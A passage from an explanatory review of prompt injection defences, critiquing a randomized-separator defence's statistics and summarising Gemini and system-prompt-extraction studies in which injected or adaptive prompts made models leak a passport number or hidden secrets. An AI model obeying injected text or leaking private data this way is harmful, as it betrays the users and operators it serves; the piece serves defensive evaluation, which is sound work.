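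Some separators work much better than others. The researchers started with 100 hand-made pairs, kept the best 20, and had an LLM produce variations over several rounds, ending with 84. Long patterns of ordinary keyboard symbols with explicit labels such as "BEGIN" worked best. Emoji separators never brought the attack success rate below 10%.

PPA addresses attackers who learn the prompt's structure by trial and error. If there are n separators, and an attack that guesses the wrong one still works with probability p, the chance that one attempt succeeds is

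1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p.

With n = 100 and p = 5%, the formula gives a success rate of 5.95% per attempt. Increasing n to 1,000 lowers it only to 5.1%, because randomizing the separator only makes it harder to guess. An injection that works with any separator still works, so PPA is a moving target only in the weak sense. At 5.95% per attempt, an attacker whose attempts are independent has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 11 attempts. The formula also assumes that the attacker tries only one separator per attempt.

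The researchers collected 1,200 attacks of 12 published kinds and ran each five times on an agent that summarises text.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.83% | 98.17% |
| GPT-4 | 1.92% | 98.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.28% | 95.73% |
| Llama 3 | 8.17% | 91.83% |

PPA stops over 98% of injections on only two of the four models, although the paper says it does so consistently across models. On Llama 3, two kinds of attack succeeded 33% and 25% of the time.

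These figures don't show how much PPA contributed, because the researchers report no results for the same attacks on an undefended agent. They also don't test the best separators without the randomness. A good fixed separator might do just as well against these attacks, which came from earlier work and were not designed to learn PPA's separators. The main test may measure how clearly the separators mark the user's text, which is the idea behind spotlighting, more than the benefit of changing them.

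Another of their experiments supports this reading. They tested five wordings of the system prompt on GPT-3.5, each with random separators from the same list, and attack success ranged from 21.2% to 94.6%. The wording evidently matters a great deal, and random separators gave almost no protection with the worst wording. The main test then used the best wording and the best separators. The researchers had tuned the separators against variants of the 20 strongest attacks in their own collection, so the results probably overstate PPA's effectiveness somewhat.

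PPA was also tested against commercial and open detectors on two public benchmarks. It came second on one, with 97.68%, and first on the other, with 99.40%. On the benchmark where it came first, its accuracy equals the share of attacks it caught, with no false alarms, which can happen only if its score includes virtually no ordinary prompts. Detectors lose points on that benchmark for flagging harmless text, so their scores aren't comparable with PPA's.

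PPA takes 0.06 milliseconds per request, plus the time to process a few extra tokens, while a detector takes 30 to 500 milliseconds. The researchers say it caused no loss on ordinary prompts but give no figures. They leave adaptive attacks and tasks other than summarising to future work. PPA is fast enough to be worth adding to a prompt that already uses delimiters, but nobody should rely on the 98% figure.

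### Attackers who keep trying

Google DeepMind tested several other defences in a way that PPA has not been tested. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how often injected text made Gemini 2.0 leak a user's passport number. They used three automated attacks, which they prepared first against the undefended model and then against each defence. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks.

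| Defence | Prepared without the defence | Prepared against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| A warning placed after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| A second model that checks the response against the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The warning did far better than the transformations, but it told the model not to reveal private information, which was the exact harm being tested. Shi and colleagues point out that the warning would hinder users who want to share such information with someone they trust.

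Results also varied between models. On the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting cut the success rate of similar attacks to between 0% and 3% without reducing the quality of ordinary email summaries. However, under one of the attacks, the model returned an empty reply 68% of the time with spotlighting, compared with 8% without it.

Retraining helped, but it didn't solve the problem either. Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks with no noticeable loss of general ability. In the scenario shown in the table, the strongest attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time. Adding the warning reduced that to 6.2%, a lower rate than for Gemini 2.0 with the warning.

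An attacker's persistence matters as much as its knowledge of the defence. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested nine configurations of a chatbot whose system prompt contained three secrets. An automated attacker sent prompts in rounds of ten, more than 20,000 in total, and adjusted them to the chatbot's replies. After 25 rounds it had not fully broken any of the defended configurations, but in longer runs it extracted secrets from every single-layer defence except output filtering. A screen that blocked suspicious prompts lasted 39 rounds, fixed delimiters lasted 84, and the most durable of the defences that failed lasted 277.

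Only the two configurations with an output filter had no detected leaks in 15,000 attacks. The filter is ordinary program code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. The researchers also counted only exact matches as leaks, so both the filter and the count could have missed a leak in altered form. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

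The other defences combined, without the filter, worked better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Of 5,000 attacks on that configuration, 23 produced a leak. The worst leak scored 0.10, and a single secret counts for 0.30, so none of them can have revealed a secret.

An output filter changes the model's answer rather than its input, so it is a different kind of defence from the others here. It works well for secrets because the owner knows in advance exactly which strings must not appear. But an injection can make an agent forward a private email without producing a forbidden string. In that case the owner has to check the action itself against what the user asked for, as the most successful defence in the Gemini tests did.
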